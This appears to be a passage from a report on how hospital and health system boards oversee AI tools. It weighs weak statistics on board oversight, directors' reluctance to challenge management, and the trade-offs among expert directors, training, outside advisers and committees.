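Some articles state that only 10% to 15% of large health system boards have formal AI oversight. One, by Censinet, cites the same reference for this figure as for its quotations from Mosaic Life Tech, a consultancy. Another Censinet article gives no source. Neither article names a survey, gives the number of boards surveyed, or defines "formal AI oversight". No public survey appears to support the figure, so boards should not rely on it.

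The number resembles one that HIT Consultant reported in early 2024, when 16% of health systems surveyed had a formal AI governance policy. Such a policy is usually management's document, so the survey did not measure what boards were doing. Neither did the 2025 survey described earlier, in which 17% of health systems had a mature governance structure. Someone could have carelessly repeated either figure as a claim about boards, but there is no proof of that.

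Public companies are a sounder comparison. The National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* found that 62% of boards had set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, but only 27% had written AI into a committee's charter. If hospital boards are similar, many have discussed AI without deciding which directors will follow up.

Health systems with several boards have the further difficulty of dividing authority between the system board and local boards. The Governance Institute's members commonly report having written rules for this, but fewer say that people understand and apply them consistently, according to Fierce Healthcare. For example, a local hospital's board might hear complaints about an AI telephone agent that the system bought. Unless the rules specify who can suspend the agent at that hospital, the local board may have to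 wait for the system board's next quarterly meeting.

### Willingness to refuse or stop

The best-known refusals come from managers. According to the AHA, for example, a management committee made CommonSpirit's 17 rejections. The AHA did not ask in its survey whether a board had ever refused or stopped an AI tool. Black Book surveyed 84 board members and 202 executives, but its questions were about spending and expected benefits, judging by Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals' AI, tech outlooks for '26*.

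Indirect evidence suggests that many boards find it hard to say no to management. SDAHO's newsletter, drawing on interviews with three governance consultants, describes directors who avoid conflict because they want to be collegial or are close to the chief executive. Of the corporate directors PwC surveyed, 81% thought their board could challenge management more effectively on strategy. More than half of hospital boards schedule a private session at every meeting, but most chief executives attend at least part of it. Directors may need time without the chief executive present to discuss doubts about an AI tool he or she has championed.

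A lack of refusals does not prove that a board is weak, because management may have filtered out the bad proposals. Directors can learn more by rehearsing decisions, and SDAHO suggests running simulations and assigning two directors to argue opposite sides. A board could invent a case in which a popular billing tool has exceeded its error limit and switching it off would cost $2 million, then see whether directors switch the tool off, ask for evidence or simply accept management's assurance.

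### Peregrine and Gupta on what boards can manage

Peregrine fears that directors short of time will resign or defer to management. He also doubts that they will recognise warnings about AI as easily as ordinary compliance problems. He has favoured involving every director, but now asks, without settling the question, whether boards should hand much of the work to committees with delegated powers, such as a technology committee.

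Ajay Gupta, the Trinity Health Mid-Atlantic vice chair who also runs an AI company, suggested in a July 2026 AHA podcast that directors may not need different questions for AI from those they ask about other matters. He said they should first ask who is responsible for AI, then how the hospital uses it, what the hospital plans to do next and what the risks are. He thinks the need for a board committee depends on the board, but that management probably needs a committee or task force. With software that transcribes meetings and sends everyone notes, for example, he thinks a board need not choose the product or ban it, but should know that management has considered the risk and made a clear decision.

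Both men want someone in management to be accountable and the board to hear about risks, but they disagree on whether an ordinary director's questions will expose a problem with AI.

Directors without technical knowledge can often question management effectively about AI if they press for evidence. Suppose a director asks whether an AI telephone agent is safe, and management replies that few patients have complained. If she then asks how management knows about the patients who did not complain, management will have to describe its sample of checked calls or admit that it has none. This method works less well when an answer is reassuring but misleading, as with low override rates. It also misses tools that management does not know about, unless someone asks how complete the inventory of AI tools is.

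Gupta's approach needs few resources, and a board could adopt it at its next meeting. But it does not solve the time problem Peregrine raises, because even familiar questions need follow-up. Delegating to a committee would help. If each of 14 directors spends six hours a year on AI, the total is 84 hours. Four committee members could instead spend 20 hours each, or 80 in total, and would learn much more. The other ten would know less and could come to depend on the four, just as Peregrine fears the whole board will come to depend on management. Those ten would need at least a short written report that includes the committee's unresolved disagreements.

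For a small hospital with a few vendor-supplied tools, Gupta's questions and an existing quality committee are probably enough. Peregrine's concern is more serious for a large system that is giving AI agents authority to act, because its directors have more limits to set and more results to read.

### Experts, training, advisers and committees

Boards that lack expertise can recruit members who have it, train their current members, hire experts or concentrate expertise in a committee. There is no good evidence that any of these approaches works in hospitals. No study appears to have compared AI errors or harm to patients at hospitals whose boards took different approaches.

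**Expert directors.** An expert can tell during the meeting when management's answer is incomplete. But one expert takes a ninth of the seats on a nine-member freestanding board, and the AHA says new members generally need one to three years to contribute fully. Other directors may also defer to the expert on questions that are not technical, such as how much risk patients should bear. A director who works in AI may have a conflict of interest when the hospital chooses a vendor, so the board needs a rule about when that person must leave the discussion.

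Demand for experts is also weaker than directors' interest in AI suggests. Of the directors PwC surveyed, 71% named AI as the main skill to strengthen, but only 27% considered specialised expertise very important in a new director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture. Most hospital boards also could not compete for experts on pay. Only 35% of health system boards paid their members in 2024, according to the AHA, while The Governance Institute says directors' pay packages in other industries often exceed $200,000.

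Training reaches every director and does not require a vacancy on the board. About half of Deloitte's respondents said their organisations gave boards basic education in AI. Boards' reported knowledge improved between Deloitte's surveys, but nothing shows that the education caused the improvement. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course still did worse when AI gave them bad advice. Directors have a different job, but they too could finish a course more confident without being better at spotting errors.

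A board could measure the effect of training at almost no cost. Beforehand, directors would read an invented AI report containing four problems, such as an average that hides one bad week. Afterwards, they would read another of similar difficulty. If they found one problem the first time and three the second, the training probably helped. Peregrine thinks boards that had their first AI briefing a few years ago need another, because the technology has changed so much since.

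**Outside advisers.** An adviser can examine one question in depth, such as whether management has put tools in the right risk tiers. The board should hire and instruct the adviser itself, because an adviser chosen by management may be reluctant to criticise management. Advisers who also sell governance software or further consulting have a reason to find problems.

Alternatively, a board could gain expertise without giving up a seat by adding someone who is not a director to one of its committees. The AHA's survey includes a question about this arrangement, so it is not new. A statistician from a local university or a nurse who manages AI at another health system could join the quality committee for a year, and the board could easily end the arrangement if it did not work.

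*AI Governance Starts in the Boardroom*, by the law and consulting firm Manatt Health, advises boards to build AI oversight into their existing structures for quality, compliance and risk. This takes few extra resources, but a committee only brings together what its members already know.

Figures that seem to show the benefits of formal governance should be read with caution. OnBoard (2026), which sells software to boards, found that boards with a written and enforced AI policy rated themselves 32 points more effective than boards with none. Besides being self-ratings, these results concern policies on directors' own use of AI, and well-run boards are more likely to write policies in the first place. Black Book Research's *2026 Health System AI Governance Resource Guide* reports that organisations with governance dashboards and clear ownership get a return on their AI nearly twice as fast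 as others. Here too, well-run organisations are more likely to have such governance in the first place, and the speed of financial return does not measure patient safety.

With so little evidence, boards should start with steps that are cheap and easy to check. Within a quarter, a board can name a responsible committee and ask for a one-page report. If the directors cannot interpret the report, they will know what training they need. If they still cannot interpret it after training, they have a good reason to bring in an outside member or recruit an expert when a seat becomes free.
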